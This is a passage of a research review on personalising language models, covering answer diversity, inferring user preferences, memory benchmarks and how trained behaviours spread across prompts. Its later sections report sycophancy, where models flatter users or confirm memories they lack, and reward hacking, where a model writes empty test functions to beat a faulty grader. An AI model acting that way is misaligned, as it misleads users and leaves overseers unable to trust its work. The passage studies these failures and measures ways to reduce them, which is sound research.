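The model must predict the first output from the description alone, so it keeps its loss low by spreading probability over everything that fits, in realistic proportions. It can predict later outputs better by learning from the earlier ones. The training therefore rewards both variety and adaptation, although the loss is still ordinary next-token prediction.

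The variety test used 22 tasks that have many valid answers, and a program checked the answers. Each model made 100 attempts per task. The table shows how many different valid answers it produced, averaged over the three model families.

| Model | Description only | Three examples only | Description and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
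| Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 42.1 | 49.2 |

In the first two rows, ordinary instruction tuning doubled the number of usable answers for someone who only describes what she wants, as the second view predicts, but cut it by more than half for someone who also supplies examples. Kang and colleagues' finding that base models give more varied replies fits the second result. The instruction-tuned models gave mostly correct answers but kept repeating them.

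Spectrum Tuning did best in all three columns. On new tasks that call for adapting to a person or a source, it mostly preserved what the pretrained model could do. Its multiple-choice accuracy matched the pretrained model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, was higher in 3 and was lower in 2. It improved more on giving answers in the right proportions, where it beat the pretrained model in 10 of 21 comparisons and did worse in 1. Ordinary instruction tuning did worse than the pretrained model in 20 of those 21.

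A drawback of the method is that the resulting models generally perform worse than instruction-tuned ones on general tests, and only about as well as pretrained ones. On one set of open-ended chat prompts, people judged that the Gemma version produced more distinct usable answers than either the pretrained or the instruction-tuned model, but on another set it only equalled the pretrained model. Many prompts in that second set had explicit requirements, such as "In five words", which the model often failed to meet. Our letter-writer would find twenty kinds of firm letter less useful if they broke the requirement that the letter not get longer. Sorensen and colleagues raise the possibility that providing the best single answer and providing a wide choice of answers conflict so much that users will need different models for each.

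### How alike the default answers are

If one assistant keeps writing the same letter, the nurse could try another company's assistant. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Hivemind* that this might not help much. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. They used a standard tool to turn the answers into vectors, then compared the vectors on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction.

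Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

For comparison, answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2, but those answers share no topic, and the current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes them as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8.

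Much of the measured sameness therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the original paper's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Nobody knows how similar people's answers would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does it constantly might be accurately reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from people in a small pilot but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

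*Artificial Hivemind* also does not establish the cause. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and text written by other models as possible causes, but they did not follow any model through its training. Their results could mean that fine-tuning narrows a model's answers, or that the pretraining data was already narrow.

A user can partly avoid the most common answer by asking for a different one. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5% used the river. They then prompted models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid what most language models would say. Over twelve topics, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The new prompts also produced many more answers that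 the labelling model could not classify, so these figures are rough.

### Training a model towards one side

A narrow default is a small problem if the model gives a different kind of answer when a user asks for one. *Artificial Hivemind* can't show whether fine-tuning also weakens the model's ability to do this. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested that ability by training models towards one side of a disagreement and checking throughout training whether they could still take the other side.

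They used everyday dilemmas with two possible answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. All the training used multiple-choice questions. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and also tried a form of RLHF on Llama and direct preference optimisation on GPT-4.1 mini.

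As intended, supervised fine-tuning soon made the models choose the trained side on nearly all new questions when the prompt mentioned no preference. But they also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt described it and told them to follow it. More training increased this decline, and so did a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. The decline extended to questions about work and family, which the team had kept out of the training.

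A model might fail here because it refuses to give the other side's answer or because it can no longer tell which answer that is. To distinguish these causes, Dierking and colleagues asked the models which of the two answers expressed a given side. In most cases where steering failed, the models also chose the wrong answer to this question. A smaller group of failures looked like refusal.

The final Llama models could hardly follow or recognise the opposing side. After a short round of training on recognition questions for both sides, both abilities rose above 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained default. This suggests that a developer can set a firm default that users can still override. But the recognition questions were worded much like the steering prompts, so some of the recovery may come from that similarity.

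Real fine-tuning is rarely this one-sided, and writing a letter is different from answering a multiple-choice question. When the models answered in their own words, they could still argue for the other side after they had lost the ability to choose its answer, but with enough training they lost both abilities. The experiment shows that one-sided training can remove a user's alternatives, but not how much this has happened in the assistants people use.

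### What the training rewards

Whether fine-tuning widens or narrows a user's choice depends on what the training rewards. Chang and colleagues penalised distance from the goal in each request, and the model got closer to many different goals. Dierking and colleagues rewarded the same side whatever the question, and the other side became hard to get from the model. The amount of fine-tuning alone would not predict these results. The choice between supervised and reinforcement learning would not predict them either, since both methods could narrow the model.

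Sorensen and colleagues trained two groups of models in the Spectrum format, each on about 3,900 texts. The first group's texts came from their collection of varied answers, and the second's came from tasks that test general capability. Given only a description, the first group produced 21.8 different valid answers and the second produced 12.7. The method and the amount of data were the same, so the difference came from the content of the data.

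Weaker evidence comes from models steered through their internal states. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) tested Olmo 3 after successive training stages. The steering score of the chat version, whose reinforcement learning rewarded human preference and refusal of harmful requests, fell from 1.8 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.3 by the end of training. The reasoning version's score fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after preference training, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. The pretrained model scored 0, so this kind of steerability appeared only with fine-tuning. All the scores are low, and they come from one model family.

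Developers may well be rewarding one kind of open-ended writing over others without intending to. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched the ratings less closely for answers that people rated about equally and for answers they disagreed about. Part of that drop is statistical, because correlations shrink when ratings are close together. But if a reward model does score one of two equally good answers higher, reinforcement learning will amplify that preference.

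Dierking and colleagues propose to limit this by letting the developer set a target for how often each perspective should appear. The best model under their objective mixes what RLHF would produce with that target:

$$p(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-w}\; q(s)^{w}$$

Here p(s) is the share of answers that express perspective s, q(s) is the target share, and w, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how strictly the developer enforces the target. Suppose that after RLHF alone, 98% of answers would advise tenants to insist on their rights and 2% would advise them to seek a compromise, and the target is 50% each. With w at 0.5, the shares become 87.5% and 12.5%. Within each perspective, the model is still more likely to give the answers with the highest reward, so in theory the developer gives up no more reward than the target requires.

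In a preliminary test with two settings, a practical version of the method raised the reward on one cultural value while bringing the answers on another closer to their target. However, the target describes a whole population of answers. A tenant who would prefer a compromise sees that advice more often, but still only by chance unless she asks for it. Dierking and colleagues have not yet tested whether a model trained this way is better at giving her that advice when she asks.

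## Can a user's goals be stated or learned well enough to act on?

The second view requires users to state their goals, because an assistant can only follow instructions it receives. The third requires a system to infer them from evidence such as a user's past choices, because a developer can't train a model towards an unknown objective. How well either approach works depends partly on the kind of goal. The nurse's request, "make this letter firmer but no longer", leaves out at least four kinds.

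| Kind of goal | In the landlord letter | What could bring it out |
|---|---|---|
| Left unsaid | She wants to keep the dates of the boiler visits, and would say so if someone asked | A longer prompt, or a question |
| Hard to put into words | She wants her aunt's tone, and would recognise it | Examples, or a choice between drafts |
| Formed on seeing a draft | She has no opinion on deadlines until she reads a version with "within 14 days" in it | A draft |
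| Changed | She wanted to sound firm last month, but has since asked the landlord to renew her lease | A new instruction, or an inference from the news about the lease |

The nurse can deal with the first kind herself by writing more. The third kind is harder, because neither a prompt nor a record of her past choices can contain a wish she hasn't formed yet. Such wishes may be common. According to psychological research cited in *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), people partly construct their preferences in context.

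### Stating more of the goal

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They listed 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20. They checked the models' answers against all 20, using scripts for some requirements and a language model for others.

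In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, but 22.9% for those that apply only in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about bad weather. A model would therefore probably keep the letter's greeting and sign-off without being told to. But if the landlord has already paid for the window, the model might leave in the complaint about it, which the nurse would want to drop.

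These guesses also depend on the model version. After an update, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of requirements when the prompt didn't state them, almost twice the share when it did. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that readers could skim.

Writing down every requirement creates a different problem, because models follow each one less reliably when the prompt lists many. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt listed 19, GPT-4o met them 85.0% of the time on average and Llama-3.3-70B 79.7%. If the failures were independent, GPT-4o would satisfy all 19 in about 5% of its answers, compared with 78% at the single-requirement rate. Some of the requirements conflicted, but models also missed many that had no obvious conflict. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones can probably handle longer lists.

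Yang and colleagues tried to solve this with two programs that decide what the prompt should contain. One rewrote the prompt and tested the result. The other chose which requirements to state and could leave out those the model met anyway. On average, the two improved accuracy by 4.8%, and the second also shortened the prompts by 41 to 45%. Both need an automatic check for every requirement, so they help only after someone has listed the requirements.

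The study examines developers' prompts and describes the problem as less serious for ordinary users, who can keep trying until one answer is good enough. That is reasonable for writing a single letter, but custom instructions are more like a developer's prompt because they apply to requests the user hasn't thought of yet.

### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask about what the user left out. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their judgements. The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. Participants either answered open-ended questions, answered yes-or-no questions, judged examples that GPT-4 had invented, or wrote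 a paragraph describing their preferences.

The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, although the study had too few participants to confirm this for the moral topic. People found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

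On the email topic, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the participants' written paragraphs than with no information about the person. This may be noise, but some participants' stated preferences differed from their later judgements. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". This participant apparently had no settled rule until a case came up, much as the nurse has no opinion on deadlines until she sees one in a draft. Invented examples can bring out such preferences, while asking for a general rule may get an answer the user will later contradict.

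Questions could also change the preferences they are meant to measure. Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing later judgements from people GPT-4 had interviewed and people who had written a paragraph. They found no difference, but they compared the share of each group that said yes to each case, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

All the predictions in this study were of yes-or-no judgements, which are much simpler than a letter. An assistant also has to recognise when it needs to ask. Yang and colleagues cite several studies in which models often failed to notice that a request was ambiguous. Some systems try to avoid asking. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes earlier research in which a system got better answers by rewriting users' instructions to fill in what was missing. This saves the user time, but the system has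 to guess what the user left out.

### Learning from a few choices

The nurse can't answer a question about her aunt's tone, but she can say which of two drafts comes closer to it. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, present a method called PReF that learns from such choices. It is a version of the user vector, in which the numbers are weights on a few reward functions that all users share:

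$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_u^{j}\,\phi^{j}(x,y)$$

Here φʲ scores answer y to prompt x on one quality, and the weight λᵤʲ is how much user u cares about that quality. The developer learns the scoring functions φʲ from many people's comparisons and doesn't have to choose the qualities beforehand. For a new user, the system only has to estimate the weights.

Suppose there are two functions, for formality and brevity, and the nurse's weights are −1 and 2. A letter that scores 0.8 on formality and 0.6 on brevity gets a reward of 0.4, and one that scores 0.3 and 0.5 gets 0.7. The difference of 0.3 means she has about a 57% chance of choosing the second letter. If she keeps choosing the first, the system changes its estimate of her weights. It also selects each new pair of answers to reduce its uncertainty about the weights as much as possible. In one test, 15 comparisons selected this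 way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) puts the user's choices into the prompt. It fine-tunes a model on many users so that the model gets better at predicting a person's next choice from a few earlier ones. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user, then uses it to write the answer.

Singh and colleagues point out that N choices between two answers can distinguish at most 2ᴺ kinds of user. Eight choices could separate the 256 combinations that the nurse's request left open only if each choice ruled out half of the remaining combinations and she never chose inconsistently.

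Both teams developed their methods mainly with users simulated by language models, then each ran a small test with people. Each win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the tailored answer, so 50% would mean no benefit.

| | PReF | FSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 84, each with two traits, such as a liking for short answers | 1,500, each with a written description |
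| Win rate, simulated users | 83% after 10 choices | 82.6%, or 90.3% when the model also described the user |
| Real people | 28 volunteers | 50 recruits |
| Win rate, real people | 67% after 15 choices | 68.2% |
| Untailored model in the test with people | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 3B |

(One sentence in *FSPO* calls the 1,500 users real, but they are simulated.)

Both methods helped real people, but apparently less than they helped simulated users, who are easier to learn about. Each simulated user in PReF had only two traits, and Singh and colleagues had a language model add to vague user descriptions until each simulated user's choices became consistent. Real people have no such descriptions, and their choices can be inconsistent. The tests with real people were also small, and the 95% confidence interval for PReF's 67% runs from 57.4% to 76.6%.

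It is also unclear how much of the gain came from tailoring, because training or selecting answers with a reward can improve them for everyone. With simulated users, IPO, an ordinary preference training method, already beat the same Llama model 72.4% of the time. Real people preferred FSPO's answers to those of a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the same data, by 72.3% to 27.7%, which is better evidence of a personal benefit. A stricter test would show each participant one answer tailored to them and one tailored to someone else.

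Shenfeld and colleagues also compared inferred preferences with stated ones, the comparison that bears most directly on the second and third views. They used the PRISM dataset, whose participants had each written a system prompt describing the answers they wanted. Answers produced with these prompts beat untailored answers 61.9% of the time. PReF's answers beat untailored answers 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. These results favor inference, but a language model judged the answers, and synthetic choices supplemented the real ones. The result could change if the participants judged the answers themselves.

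Like other methods that represent a user as a vector, PReF would have trouble with a tone as unusual as the aunt's. On PRISM, with 40 choices per person, using more than six reward functions brought little improvement. GPT-4's labels for the functions learned from simulated users included informal versus formal and concise versus elaborate.

The estimated weights may also be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods of this type, including PReF, for treating each user's weights as exact and for estimating them without using patterns shared with other users. PReF does account for uncertainty when it selects questions, but not when it scores answers. If it did both, it could choose a safer letter when it had little information about the nurse.

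### Remembering a preference and noticing a change

An assistant that has learned a preference still has to apply it later. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tests this with PrefEval, a benchmark of 3,000 preferences and matching questions on 20 topics. Without a reminder, models followed the user's preference less than 10% of the time in conversations of 10 turns, or about 3,000 tokens. Fine-tuning on the benchmark raised this rate, and the improvement carried over to longer conversations. Developers can therefore train this skill once for all users, which supports the second view.

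Later benchmarks include preferences that develop over time. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, which has over 180 histories of 20 invented people whose preferences change with events in their lives. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) starts from the real activity of 200 social media users, who averaged more than 4,000 actions each in 30 days. Its software infers preferences from these actions, keeps those with repeated support, and generates conversations to match. This is more realistic, but what people do on social media may not reflect what they want from an assistant.

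To find out how often preferences change, Li, Paranjape and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants described new experiences they had planned and, for each one, rated six preferences it might affect on a seven-point scale. They rated the same preferences again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 experiences, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Most experiences changed little, but someone who uses an assistant for months will probably have a few that change several of their preferences.

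The team used these results to build a benchmark of 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation. A life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without saying what she now prefers. The model later chooses among five replies. If the preference has changed, one of the replies fits the old preference.

Of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The test is harder than everyday use, because the team kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history.

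All 25 models chose the outdated preference more often than if their errors had been evenly spread, but only slightly. The outdated preference made up 29.2% of wrong answers on average, compared with an expected 25%. The models also did badly with preferences that had not changed, where accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points higher, so most of the errors have a cause other than outdated preferences.

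A smaller test gives clearer evidence that models have trouble with changes in a user's preferences. On 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon saw only the relevant conversations and scored 27.0% and 58.0%, slightly below their scores with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points, respectively. People could usually work out the change without being told. When three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority chose the intended new preference on 86.7% of 60 questions. However, their task was easier because they chose between short descriptions of preferences rather than full replies.

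Memory tools didn't solve the problem. When software replaced the full history with ten turns that it judged relevant or most recent, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%. The software may have missed turns that mattered. In the landlord letter example, a search for the nurse's preferences about letters would probably miss a message saying she has asked to renew her lease, because it doesn't mention tone. An agent that took notes on the relevant conversations also did worse than a model that read them directly.

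On this evidence, users should state a change in what they want when they notice it. But if the assistant can detect from the news about the lease that the nurse's preference may have changed, it could ask whether she still wants to sound firm instead of inferring her new preference. The benchmark's multiple-choice format doesn't allow such a question.

An assistant can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems with four language models. Systems that search past conversations rarely supplied the applicable preference when the assistant had to make a decision. A system that kept its memory in files was better at this, but it applied preferences too widely. With such a system, the nurse's preference for being blunt with her landlord could carry over into a message to a patient's family. *PairPref* (2026) therefore tests whether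 an assistant can hold a preference back as well as follow it.

### When approval is misleading evidence

PReF and FSPO learn from the answers people like when they read them, and the tests with real people measured success the same way. But an answer a user likes when she reads it may not serve her goal. The nurse may enjoy a draft that calls the landlord a disgrace, although a calmer one would get the boiler repaired sooner. She may also prefer an assistant that tells her how patient she has been. A system that learns from her choices will then learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy.

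In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the training signal that limited flattery.

Storing information about a user can give an assistant more ways to be sycophantic. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant accepts a false statement about the world, confirms a memory it doesn't have, or goes along with an exaggerated statement of the user's values. In the second case, the nurse might say "as I told you, he promised to replace the boiler in March", and the assistant might put this in the letter even though she had never mentioned it.

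In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of context with real users. For two weeks, 38 US students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without each student's context. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the poster was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

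In some tests, the models received the student's full conversations. In others, they received a memory profile, which summarized what the conversations revealed about the student. The table shows estimated changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
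| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Giving models the same profile with and without the instruction could test this. If they are right, developers could reduce the problem by telling the model to use the profile for style and relevant facts but not for judging who was right.

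Context can also increase agreement even when it contains nothing about the user. When the researchers gave the models unrelated conversations of similar length, sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama's results are less reliable than the other models' because it produced nonsense with 38% of the students' conversations, and the team excluded those cases.

The study also tested whether models adopt a user's point of view. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained US policies with and without a student's conversations, and the students rated how closely the explanations matched their politics. Adding the conversations made no significant difference on its own. But when a model could correctly infer a student's views, the match was closer by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. Models that get better at inferring users' views may therefore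 also reflect those views more in their explanations.

It is hard to say when this becomes a fault. The assistant should take the nurse's point of view if she asks for a letter that argues her side, but not if she asks whether she has a good case. Her preferences are the same either way, and only the request shows which answer she needs.

GPT 5.1's result suggests that an assistant can use information about a user without becoming more agreeable, though the model gave sycophantic answers 41% of the time without any context. Jain and colleagues suggest that models may be able to detect when they are mirroring a user, which would let developers intervene in tasks where this is unwanted. Developers could also collect some of users' judgements later. A week after sending the letter, the nurse knows whether the landlord has repaired the boiler, and her opinion of the draft may have changed.

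## Does a behaviour trained for one setting stay there?

Once a developer knows what one user wants, it still has to provide it without changing what everyone else gets. Suppose the company behind the nurse's assistant trains a "blunt" mode for people in a dispute with their landlord. If the training also makes the ordinary assistant blunter, people who never chose the mode will get curt recipes and condolence letters, with no setting to turn off. The nurse will also get blunter answers when she wants to be gentle with a patient's family. Both are examples of spillover, where a behaviour appears outside the setting it was trained for. A separate adapter for each user would keep one person's changes out of other people's answers, but many products use one set of weights for all their users and modes.

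### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case from ChatGPT, which used to offer an optional personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

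Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they came from. Nerdy mode accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response elsewhere.

OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward it had designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned these creatures, which OpenAI had not intended.

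It had applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the share of responses with a goblin rose from 2% to 8% with the prompt, it might rise from 0.025% to 0.1% without it. Both are fourfold increases, but most people not using the prompt would still never see a goblin.

Reusing the model's own outputs as training data could then reinforce the habit. The reward makes the model mention goblins more often, some of those outputs are used for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns from them without any Nerdy reward. OpenAI found many examples mentioning goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

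OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. This was too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy mode, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did with the mode off. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning certain creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

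The parallel rise with and without the prompt is good evidence of spillover. But OpenAI describes no comparison run without the Nerdy reward, so its account can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused outputs. The case was also unusually easy to detect, because OpenAI could count uses of the word "goblin". It would have been harder to notice a "blunt" mode making every answer slightly less kind, because no particular word would have marked the change.

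### Why some habits spread and others stay

To explain cases like this one, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* proposes that a model's default persona, the character it shows when the prompt doesn't ask for another, also influences its behaviour when a system prompt gives it a different role. On this account, training under a prompt that produces a character close to the default will change the default too, so the behaviour will spread. If the prompt produces a very different character, the behaviour should mostly stay with that character.

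The paper measures how well a behaviour stays in place by its narrowness:

$$\Delta(s) = B(s;s) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s' \in S} B(s';s)$$

Here B(s′; s) is how often a model trained under system prompt s shows the behaviour under system prompt s′, and S is the set of other prompts that don't ask for the behaviour. Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." It then mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under those in S, so the narrowness was 16.6 percentage points. It would have been 56.0 if the model had never mentioned goblins under the prompts in S.

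The team trained two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, praising wrong answers, and reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. They used 15 different system prompts for each, which makes 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model from its default persona:

$$d(s) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L}\big[1-\cos\big(\mu_\ell(s),\,\mu_\ell(s_0)\big)\big]$$

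In this formula, s₀ is the default (no added system prompt), μ_ℓ(s) is the model's average internal state at layer ℓ over 10,000 web texts, and L is a set of middle layers. The distance is 0 when the averages point in the same direction.

Behaviours stayed narrower when the training prompt was further from the default. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract states the opposite of these results.) A developer could therefore use distance to judge before training which of two prompts is more likely to confine a behaviour, but the paper warns against using it to estimate how far a particular behaviour will spread.

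Correlation alone doesn't show that closeness to the default causes spillover, so the team also tried to change that closeness. In one experiment, they taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued the same training under a persona prompt. The table shows averages for three persona prompts.

| Training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
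| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On its own, the second stage produced almost no goblins under other prompts, but after the first stage it raised their rate from 46.4% to 68.0%. The effect also appeared when the two stages taught unrelated behaviours. After goblin training with no system prompt, the narrowness of praise for wrong answers fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

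In another experiment, the team first trained a model to respond to web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. This moved the prompt's persona closer to the default without teaching any of the four behaviours. In later training under that prompt, the narrowness of reward hacking fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, so the model did it just as often under other prompts. Narrowness fell much less for goblins, from 61.9 to 51.3. Moving one persona towards another unrelated to the training prompt had no consistent effect.

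In related work, *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were trained on stories with contrasting characters, the assistant took on the behaviour of the character that resembled it more.

Because these experiments use small models, a team can train 120 of them and change only the system prompt, whereas OpenAI had to reconstruct what had happened in a product with many overlapping changes. But the results don't reproduce the ChatGPT case very well. The "playful mentor" prompt is the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, yet the goblin mentions trained under it mostly stayed within that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9. ChatGPT's longer training under its default persona and the reuse of its outputs could explain the difference, but experiments on small models can't confirm this.

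The two studies also count spillover differently. If 7.8% of Nerdy responses and 0.1% of all others mentioned a goblin, narrowness would be 7.7 points, close to the maximum of 7.8. But a third of all goblin mentions would still be outside Nerdy mode, as in ChatGPT. For a company with millions of users, a behaviour can be narrow by the paper's measure and still reach many people who didn't ask for it. The paper also tested only fixed system prompts, but in real use the setting may come from earlier messages or a pasted document.

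### Keeping the default persona fixed

If spillover works by changing the default persona, a developer can try to prevent it by penalising such changes during training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* calls this persona-preserving regularisation. For supervised fine-tuning, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(s) + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_0(\cdot \mid s_0,x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_0,x)\big)\Big]$$

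The first term trains the model to show the behaviour under the training prompt s. In the second, f₀ is the original model, f_θ is the model in training, and D_KL measures how much their answers differ with no added system prompt. Suppose the original model mentions goblins 1% of the time in that setting. If the new model did so 40% of the time, the penalty would be about 0.46, and if it stayed at 1%, the penalty would be 0. The second term does not penalise mentions of goblins under the training prompt.

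With the "helpful assistant" prompt, which had let goblins spread widely, this cut Qwen's goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%. Llama's reward-hacking rate under other prompts fell from 87.1% to 24.5%, so considerable spillover remained.

The team also tested a version for reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which ran a test function that the model could write itself, so an empty test function earned as much reward as a correct solution. The table shows results under four system prompts, including one that forbade reward hacking. The accuracy figures are averages across the four prompts.

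| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 41.8–54.7% |
| With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model | 40.3% | 0% |
| With the default persona preserved | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

The usual penalty also eliminated reward hacking, but the model learned little else. Preserving the default persona kept the full accuracy gain. That gain is small, and the figures come from three training runs whose results varied by several points, so the comparison needs to be repeated on larger models.

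In this test the regulariser suppressed reward hacking even under the training prompt, so it prevented the behaviour instead of confining it to that prompt. The team suggests that the model rarely found the exploit and so had few chances to learn it. This outcome is ideal when nobody wants the behaviour. For the nurse, who wants bluntness in one setting, the supervised results are more relevant, because in those tests the behaviour stayed in the setting it was trained for.

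### Feedback meant for one kind of request

Spillover can also happen within one person's requests. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) considers feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." A model that applies this too broadly will also leave emojis out of messages to friends.

Their method, C3PO, turns one sentence of feedback into training data.

1. GPT-4 writes requests to which the feedback applies, and similar requests to which it does not. For a rule about Python code, the second group includes a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular.
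2. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing dataset.
3. The model answers all of them as usual, then revises its answers to the first group to follow the feedback.
4. Preference training teaches it to prefer the revised answers in the first group. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to keep its original answers to everything else.

The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{relevant}) + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{similar})$$

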